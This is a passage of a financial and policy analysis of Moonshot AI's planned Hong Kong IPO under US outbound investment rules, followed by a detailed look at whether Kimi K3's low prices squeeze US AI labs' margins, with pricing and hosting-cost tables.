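Moonshot's likely listing date is very close to Treasury's deadline. If its application moves at the median pace for Hong Kong, its shares would start trading in the second half of March 2027 at the earliest.

A final rule issued on 13 March 2027 might not apply to a sale later that month. Treasury issued Part 850 on 28 October 2024, and it took effect 66 days later. With the same interval, Part 851 would take effect on about 18 May 2027, and Moonshot could list in March or April under the present rules and the December 2025 answers. But Treasury could finish early, allow less time before the rule takes effect, or miss its deadline.

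The proposal is not retroactive, according to Wiley, and the US Treasury intends to keep applying the old rules to deals made while they were in force. An American fund that lawfully buys IPO shares in April would not have to sell them in June, but it might have trouble buying more in a later sale if the new exception were narrower.

A long delay would matter most if Moonshot needed another private round. An American fund could try to show under the current rules that K3 was below the threshold, but that argument would not help under Part 851. The company's planned Shanghai listing would also probably come after the new rule, so Americans who wanted A shares would need to check the final text.

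Investors may soon be able to ask Treasury confidentially whether a proposed investment is prohibited. The COINS Act requires Treasury to set up a process for this, according to Latham & Watkins. A large fund considering a cornerstone stake could then get an answer before its name appeared in the prospectus.

### Political pressure on the banks

Members of Congress have pressed American banks to stay out of Chinese listings that the law allows. In August 2026 Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House select committee on China, demanded that US banks leave the Hong Kong IPO of the fashion retailer Shein. The outbound investment rules in Part 850 were written for chips, quantum computing and AI, so his demand went well beyond what they prohibit.

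In April 2025, Moolenaar had similarly urged JPMorgan and Bank of America to withdraw from the Hong Kong listing of CATL, a Chinese maker of car batteries. CATL was on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies but denied having military ties. Both banks stayed, and CATL raised more than $4.5 billion that May. The committee later subpoenaed the two banks for documents about their work on the deal.

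Bank of America knows from the CATL case that working on Moonshot's offering could bring a congressional investigation, but Bloomberg reported that it joined anyway. It may have judged an investigation tolerable. The CATL case is only a partial guide, though, because the White House's accusations against Moonshot would make it harder for a bank to present this listing as ordinary business.

Moonshot could lower the risk by excluding investors located in the United States, as CATL did. This exclusion would mainly reduce Moonshot's and its banks' exposure to US securities lawsuits. American fund managers with offices in Hong Kong or London may still be able to buy shares, depending on the offering's terms. American banks could also still work on the deal, though Moolenaar wanted them to withdraw from CATL's.

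Investors may also be growing more cautious even where no rule requires it. On 4 December, Nanos and colleagues wrote that capital markets were "putting the brakes on anything related to China". This was a general observation about markets in a discussion of the semiconductor industry, so it doesn't measure demand for Moonshot's shares. But a fund that expects stricter rules may prefer not to start buying shares in a company it could have trouble investing in next year.

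Treasury's plans add to that uncertainty. Ryan Majerus, a former US trade official, told Wiseman and Tang he expected the long process of rewriting the rules to "put more teeth behind the outbound investment program".

### The dispute over restricting capital

Supporters of restrictions argue that "capital can accelerate military-relevant capabilities just as surely as technology transfer can", as Craig Singleton of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank that favours a hard line on China, told Wiseman and Tang. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave a similar reason for the proposal, and Congress wrote the COINS Act to keep American money out of China's military modernisation and surveillance, according to *Treasury Proposes Rule to Implement COINS Act Outbound Investment Curbs* (2026), a copy of Treasury's press release.

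Their argument applies fairly well to Moonshot's IPO. The company could spend $3 billion to $5 billion on computing and staff, and anyone, including the Chinese army, can use an open-weight model. The money would also pay for Huawei chips. US export controls do not stop Moonshot from buying them, but a limit on capital could restrict this spending.

The exception for listed shares looks weak from this point of view. If the United States is worried about cash, it makes little sense to block a $100 million private investment and allow the same investment a few months later, once the shares are listed. If it is worried about prestige and know-how, it might have more reason to restrict the banks than small shareholders, who can't do much for Moonshot. Goldman Sachs can introduce the company to hundreds of investors and help it prepare accounts that they will trust.

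The exception still has a reasonable defence. Americans own Chinese shares through pension funds and through index funds, which buy whatever is in a market index. Without the exception, Treasury would have to make thousands of funds check each company's activities, or publish a list of forbidden companies. It already has a list for the cases it considers most serious. Exempting ordinary trading lets it concentrate on investors who are likely to influence the company.

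Opponents of broader rules worry about the cost to American business. In comments on the original rules, the US-China Business Council urged the government to expand them sparingly and only after careful consultation (USCBC, 2024). It argued that the United States should not copy China's system of requiring approval or notification for overseas investments in loosely defined sensitive areas. The council's members are American companies with money at stake in China, but its objection to loose definitions applies quite well to a ban on every AI system.

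Rhodium Group warns that if American firms have to stay out and European ones don't, the Europeans will get the profits and the contacts. Companies may also come to see American partners and executives as liabilities, since their involvement can bring a deal under US rules. Rhodium therefore expects Washington to press its trading partners to adopt similar restrictions.

The strongest objection in Moonshot's case is that it can probably find the money elsewhere, as it did in its private rounds. If Americans would have bought a fifth of a $5 billion offering, Moonshot would need another $1 billion from buyers in China, the Gulf or Europe, and might have to accept a lower price. Selling the same shares for 10 percent less would cost it $500 million, which would hurt but fall far short of stopping its next model.

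SenseTime sold its shares without American buyers in 2021, but Moonshot's offering would be several times larger and might come shortly before DeepSeek's. Losing American demand could hurt more in a year crowded with listings, particularly if Moonshot wants a higher valuation relative to sales than investors have given Zhipu.

Restrictions on capital and chips also affect each other. Moonshot already has trouble getting the chips it wants, so each extra dollar is worth less to it than to an American competitor. While this is true, a ban on American IPO investors would probably slow the company less than the November limits on overseas data centres. If Huawei's production improves or the US grants Moonshot licences for H200s, money will become a bigger constraint, so restricting it would have more effect.

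## Whether cheap open-weight models cut US labs' margins

Constantin wrote in her September article on the filing for The Next Web that Moonshot had been heavily undercutting American companies' prices, and that cheaper Chinese models were already part of the debate over what OpenAI and Anthropic are worth.

The argument is that K3 was nearly as good as the best American models and had a lower price. Anyone may download and host it, so competition between hosts should push the price down towards the cost of the computing. Because customers can switch models easily, the US labs have to cut their prices or lose sales, and they earn less either way.

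Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), published two days after K3's launch, gave the fullest version of this argument. An unnamed AI investor said that open models would eventually handle 95 percent of business queries and that the other 5 percent might go to OpenAI or Anthropic. Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, said that cheaper models can cost up to 50 times less for routine work.

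Dubach, in *I Tried Kimi K3 Inside Claude Code*, argued that a rival can hurt US labs' margins if it stays close to the best models, charges less and works with the software customers already use. Wing's *Kimi*, an essay from a venture capital firm, quotes the investor Gavin Baker as writing that lower margins for model developers would help every other part of the AI industry, from power companies to software makers.

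### The fall in technology shares

Share prices fell sharply on Friday 17 July, the day after Moonshot announced K3.

| Share or index | Fall on 17 July |
|---|---|
| Zhipu | 28.5 percent |
| MiniMax | 15.6 percent |
| SoftBank | 9.0 percent |
| TSMC, the chip manufacturer | 7 percent |
| KOSPI (South Korea) | More than 6 percent |
| Nikkei (Japan) | More than 4 percent |
| Meta | More than 2.4 percent by early afternoon |
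| Nvidia | More than 2 percent |
| Nasdaq 100 (US) | 1.0 percent by early afternoon |

The Zhipu and MiniMax figures come from a commentary on 钛媒体, and Nvidia's from the Colorado broadcaster KRDO. The Next Web's *A Chinese open-source model just triggered another AI selloff* gives the falls in the Korean and Japanese indexes. The other figures come from Gordon (2026), *Markets may have just experienced their second DeepSeek shock*.

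K3 was only one of several causes. Gordon notes that chip shares were already falling before the launch. The Next Web also blames the Iran war, worries about interest rates and inflation, and disappointing results from Netflix and TSMC. But TSMC had reported a 77 percent rise in quarterly operating profit, so investors must have hoped for more or had other reasons to sell. According to KRDO, Google's parent, Alphabet, had fallen 4 percent on the Thursday after reports that it was delaying a flagship model. It fell another 2 percent on the Friday.

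The sell-off is also a poor test of the argument because OpenAI and Anthropic were not publicly traded. Investors often treat SoftBank as a stand-in for OpenAI, so its 9 percent fall is the best evidence that they expected K3 to hurt a US lab. But the whole Japanese market fell that day, which probably explains part of SoftBank's drop.

Some of the other share-price falls don't fit the argument. Semafor's *Kimi K3 threatens AI business models* (2026) pointed out that running K3 takes several million dollars' worth of Nvidia chips, so its success should be good for Nvidia. Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft rent out computing, so they can earn money from open models too. Morningstar's *Kimi 3.0 Might Be a DeepSeek Moment* called the fall in their shares "misplaced".

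Zhipu and MiniMax, which compete with Moonshot most directly, fell furthest. Zhipu lost another 19.6 percent on the Monday, bringing its loss over two trading days to about 42 percent. Investors seem to have thought K3 was a bigger threat to other Chinese developers than to American technology companies.

According to Quartz's *A little-known Chinese AI startup shook Wall Street*, some analysts later backed away from the comparison with the DeepSeek scare of January 2025 because a model of K3's size still needs so much computing power. US shares had also recovered quickly from that scare.

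### K3's price advantage in July and October

Gordon reports that K3's output cost $15 per million tokens at launch, while Anthropic charged $50 for Claude Fable 5's. K3 was therefore 70 percent cheaper than the model it came closest to matching.

Bloomberg reported in *China's Moonshot plans IPO in 6 months after AI breakthrough* that K3 cost roughly as much as Anthropic's Sonnet, a less expensive Claude model, and more than other Chinese models. DeepSeek charged $0.87 per million output tokens for V4, about a seventeenth of K3's price.

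By October the comparison with the American models had changed:

| Model | On sale | Output price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | July | $50 |
| Kimi K3 | July | $15 |
| DeepSeek V4 | July | $0.87 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | October | $20 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | October | $10 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | October | $10 |

Willison reports that Moonshot's K3.1 Pro costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, the same as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and half the price of Claude Opus 5.5. A faster version of K3.1 Pro costs twice as much, which matches the price of Opus 5.5 at normal speed.

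Anthropic charged $50 for the model that led Artificial Analysis' ranking in July and $20 for the one that led it when K3.1 Pro came out. Moonshot cut its own price by a third in those three months, but its discount relative to Anthropic's top-scoring model still shrank from 70 percent to 50 percent.

This looks like price pressure from cheap open-weight models, but there could be other explanations. Opus and Fable are separate product lines, so Anthropic may not have cut the price of any existing product. It may also have found a cheaper way to run a model this good. Competition from OpenAI and Google would push Anthropic's prices down even if Moonshot did not exist.

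### Why cheaper tokens don't always mean cheaper work

Customers want finished work, and models use very different numbers of tokens to produce it. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and customers pay for that reasoning as output. K3 always reasons, though users can adjust how much.

Suppose a programmer gives a model 100,000 tokens of code and asks it to fix a fault. At October prices, the cost depends on how much the model writes:

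| Model | Output tokens | Input cost | Output cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20,000 | $0.40 | $0.40 | $0.80 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 20,000 | $0.20 | $0.20 | $0.40 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 60,000 | $0.20 | $0.60 | $0.80 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 100,000 | $0.20 | $1.00 | $1.20 |

In this example, which uses invented token counts, K3.1 Pro loses its whole price advantage over Opus 5.5 if it generates three times as many tokens.

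K3 took about two and a half times as long as Fable 5 on Artificial Analysis' office-work test. It may have generated more tokens, or it may have run on slower or busier chips. Even if it generated two and a half times as many tokens, K3 would have cost less than Fable 5 in July, because its output price was less than a third of Fable 5's.

The price of repeated input can affect a buyer's bill more than either headline price. A coding agent may reread the same 100,000 tokens at each of 20 steps, for a total of 2 million input tokens. That costs $6 at K3's full input price of $3 per million. But Moonshot charges only $0.30 per million for material its system has recently processed, according to its price list, Kimi (2026). If all the rereading qualifies, the bill falls to 87 cents. Buyers who compare only the standard prices could easily choose a model that costs them more.

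A model with cheaper tokens can cost more overall if it makes more mistakes. Suppose K3.1 Pro's tokens cost 40 cents less per task than Opus 5.5's, but it fails five more tasks in every 100, and a programmer paid $60 an hour needs ten minutes to fix each failure. Over 100 tasks, the customer saves $40 on tokens but spends an extra $50 on wages.

### Hosting a 2.8-trillion-parameter model

Few customers can avoid Moonshot's prices by running K3 themselves. A rack of the Nvidia Blackwell chips that run it well costs $4 million to $6 million, according to *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* (Ji and Pedone, 2026). Hosting an open model also takes more technical expertise than using a closed one (Fortune, 2026).

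A $5 million rack that lasts four years costs $1.25 million a year. If electricity, space and staff add $500,000 a year, the total is about $4,800 a day. Summarising 200,000 tokens of contracts through Moonshot's API costs 75 cents, so buying a rack is cheaper only for a company that needs more than about 6,400 such summaries a day. A large bank might have that much work, but most businesses don't.

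Specialist hosts can spread the cost over many customers, so under this argument, they should undercut Moonshot. But on the day Moonshot released the weights, seven companies were already offering K3 through OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can choose among hundreds of models, and most initially charged exactly what Moonshot did, according to Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*.

The hosting company Doubleword charges Moonshot's price for immediate answers but half as much for jobs it can run overnight, when it presumably has idle chips. K3 uses only about 50 billion of its parameters for each token, according to The Standard's *Moonshot AI releases full model weights of its Kimi K3*. A host with enough customers to keep its machines busy should therefore be able to serve it fairly cheaply.

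K3's licence probably also keeps prices up. Under the text Moonshot AI published with the weights, the $20 million threshold for commercial hosts counts all the revenue of a company and its affiliates, not just what they earn from K3. A cloud company with sales of $25 million would need an agreement even if it expected to earn only $100,000 from K3.

A company of any size can run K3 solely for its own staff without an agreement. A company also needs no agreement to build K3 into a specific feature of its own product, such as a coding tool. But if that product has more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue, it must prominently display the name "Kimi K3".

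The technology blog Interconnected calls the $20 million threshold "comically low", since nearly every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it. If Moonshot takes a share of each host's revenue, the host has to recover that money from customers. With a 30 percent share, a host charging $15 would keep $10.50 to cover computing and profit. That leaves much less room to cut prices than the host would have with a model anyone could resell freely.

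The licence also makes K3 easier for the US government to restrict. Hosts of earlier Kimi models could download the weights and sell access without a contract with Moonshot. Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official, has argued that courts might not let the government ban that kind of use, because a download could count as an exempt transfer of information. Interconnected points out that a contract with Moonshot is plainly a business transaction, which sanctions could prohibit.

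### The talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google

Reuters reported in late August that Moonshot was seeking up to 30 percent of the three cloud companies' K3 revenue, citing three people familiar with the talks, according to Channel Insider's *Moonshot AI Seeks 30% Kimi K3 Revenue Share From US Cloud Giants* (2026). The talks were still at an early stage.

The Next Web's *Moonshot AI wants 30% of what US clouds earn from Kimi K3* reports that, besides the percentage, the companies had to settle how to audit the number of tokens sold and what data Moonshot could see. Moonshot had reason to want an independent check because the cloud company would both count the tokens and pay according to that count. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had meanwhile suggested putting Moonshot on trade blacklists, which would have made any agreement risky.

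Microsoft's customers could use K3 by then. The American hosting company Fireworks AI had made it available on Foundry, Microsoft's platform for AI models, by 30 July, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 reaches enterprise users through Fireworks on Microsoft Foundry* (2026). But Microsoft's *FW-Kimi-K3*, the model's catalogue entry, describes Fireworks on Foundry as a "Non-Microsoft Product" and warns that customers' data will leave Microsoft's systems. A bank or hospital with strict rules about data might reject the service for that reason.

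Amazon seems to have reached an agreement first. On 21 September, 吕 (2026), in *Kimi与海外云厂商分成模式正式落地*, reported that Amazon had added K3 to Bedrock, its service for AI models, and that the revenue-sharing plan had formally taken effect. TMTPost had published nearly the same text 11 minutes earlier, under the title *亚马逊官宣接入Kimi K3，Kimi与海外云厂商分成模式正式落地*. The two reports probably come from the same briefing, so they shouldn't count as independent confirmation. TMTPost cites an Amazon announcement for K3's addition to Bedrock but gives no source for the revenue sharing, and neither report gives a percentage. According to both, Alibaba's cloud business has a similar arrangement.

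Amazon sells both Claude and K3 on Bedrock, which makes switching between them easier. A company can move work to K3 without finding a new supplier or sending its data to Moonshot's servers. Amazon would lose some revenue from Claude but gain some from K3, so it has less reason to worry than Anthropic does.

### How many customers have switched

Switching is technically easy, and a developer may need to change little more than an address and a model name. Dubach ran K3 inside Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and Willison tried K3.1 Pro with a short command that works with any service using OpenAI's standard format.

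The most striking evidence that people switch to Chinese models is usage on OpenRouter, where the five most-used models in mid-July all came from Chinese companies: Tencent, Xiaomi, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Zhipu. Kimi was not among them, so the trend had started before K3.

OpenRouter ranks models by tokens, which overstates how much cheap models matter to US labs' income. A million output tokens from Claude Fable 5 brought in as much money as 57 million from DeepSeek V4. OpenRouter's customers are also especially likely to try a cheaper model, because they are developers who want to choose among models. A large company that contracts directly with OpenAI or Anthropic wouldn't show up in the figures.

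Andy Fang, chief technology officer of the American delivery service DoorDash, told Fortune that the company was moving "lower-level work" to Kimi. He said the results were better and cheaper. Augusto Marietti, chief executive of the software company Kong, told Axios that use of open-weight models had surged over the previous quarter because the flagship models were "too expensive".

These executives are describing real decisions, but they are not a representative sample, and some have an interest in the outcome. Mozilla, for instance, has championed open software for decades. Fang's example doesn't show how much DoorDash had been paying US labs for the work it moved, or whether it spent the savings on using Claude or GPT for harder tasks.

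Trust and support may keep other customers from switching to cheaper models. The Next Web argues that incumbents still lead in security and in how well their products fit a company's systems. VKTR, a business technology site, similarly says that the tools around a model, such as Claude Code, protect a lab better than the model itself does. In his experiment, Dubach kept the tool and replaced the model, which suggests that this protection has limits.

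### What a price cut does to gross margin

SemiAnalysis estimates that Anthropic's gross margin on API sales is above 80 percent, according to Wing's essay. Audited figures in Anthropic's securities filings would be better evidence, since an outside firm has to guess what the company pays for computing. The estimate still helps gauge how much a price war could hurt.

Suppose Anthropic earns exactly 80 percent on Fable 5's output. It then spends $10 on computing for each $50 of sales. If it cuts the price and its costs stay the same, the margin falls slowly at first and then quickly:

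| Price per million output tokens | Price cut | Gross profit | Gross margin | Sales volume needed for the same gross profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | None | $40 | 80 percent | Unchanged |
| $37.50 | 25 percent | $27.50 | 73 percent | 1.5 times |
| $25 | 50 percent | $15 | 60 percent | 2.7 times |
| $15 | 70 percent | $5 | 33 percent | 8 times |

Anthropic could halve its price and still have a higher margin than most manufacturers. Matching K3's price would hurt the company far more, because it would have to sell eight times as many tokens, and pay for eight times as much computing, to earn what it did before.

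The table holds costs fixed, but they usually fall over time. If Anthropic can serve Opus 5.5 for $4 per million output tokens, its margin at $20 is still 80 percent. Its margin therefore may not have fallen between July and October, even though prices did.

A high gross margin also doesn't make a lab profitable, because it excludes the cost of training new models. VKTR reports that OpenAI projected a loss of $14 billion for 2026 and had committed to spending about $600 billion on infrastructure through 2030. A lab with those commitments needs a large gross profit in dollars, and a price war could leave it short of money even if its gross margin stayed high.

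The July sell-off reflected a wider fear that AI spending might not pay off. The largest cloud companies were on course to spend about $700 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026. Torsten Sløk of the investment firm Apollo warned that competition from Chinese and open models could reduce AI revenue before this spending pays off, and even push the economy into recession, according to The Next Web.

### Paying more for the best model

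US labs can answer that customers will keep paying extra for their best models, at least for difficult work. Nearly everyone who argues that cheap open-weight models cut the labs' margins accepts this. The investor Axios cited left 5 percent of queries to OpenAI and Anthropic, and businesses in the Axios article reserved premium models for their hardest problems.

A US lab can still get most of a customer's spending from a small share of the queries. By Krikorian's figure, a premium model costs 50 times as much as a cheap one, so a query might cost $1 on the premium model and 2 cents on the cheap one. If a customer moves 95 of 100 such queries to the cheap model, it spends $5 on the premium model and $1.90 on the cheap one, and the US lab gets 72 percent of the total.

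But it used to get $100, so it would need 20 times as much difficult work to recover. The example is deliberately extreme, since "up to 50 times" is the top of Krikorian's range and hard queries use more tokens than easy ones. Still, US labs could keep the most valuable customers and a high margin on each sale while losing much of their revenue.

Demand might grow enough to make up for this. When AI becomes cheaper, companies use it for jobs that weren't worth automating before, and some of those jobs will need the best model. Baker's optimism about the rest of the industry depends on this kind of growth. Offsetting a 25 percent price cut takes only about 50 percent more sales, which seems achievable in a market growing this fast. Matching K3's price would take an eightfold increase, which is much harder, especially for a lab short of chips.

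Semafor suggests that the labs might also keep their strongest models private and use them to build their own software businesses, which would protect the models from distillation. This would be a drastic way to defend their margins, because the labs would then compete with many of their current customers.

### The same pressure on Moonshot

Falling prices probably threaten Moonshot's margins more than Anthropic's. Moonshot's K3.1 Pro is the same size as K3, so each token should take about the same computing power, yet Moonshot charges a third less for it. If the company earned a 50 percent margin on K3, it would earn 25 percent on K3.1 Pro. If its margin on K3 was less than a third, it would now lose money on every K3.1 Pro token, unless it has found a cheaper way to run the model.

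Gordon writes that Chinese AI companies are willing to sacrifice profit to win market share. They also have some cost advantages, including cheaper electricity and methods that get more out of each chip. But Moonshot's Chinese competitors share these advantages, and some charge much less than it does. DeepSeek cut its prices by 75 percent shortly before K3's launch, according to The Next Web.

Open weights make it harder for Moonshot to raise its price, because dissatisfied customers can get the same model from another host. The revenue-sharing agreements make up for some of that, but Moonshot earns less from them when prices fall. A 30 percent share is $4.50 at a price of $15 but $3 at $10.
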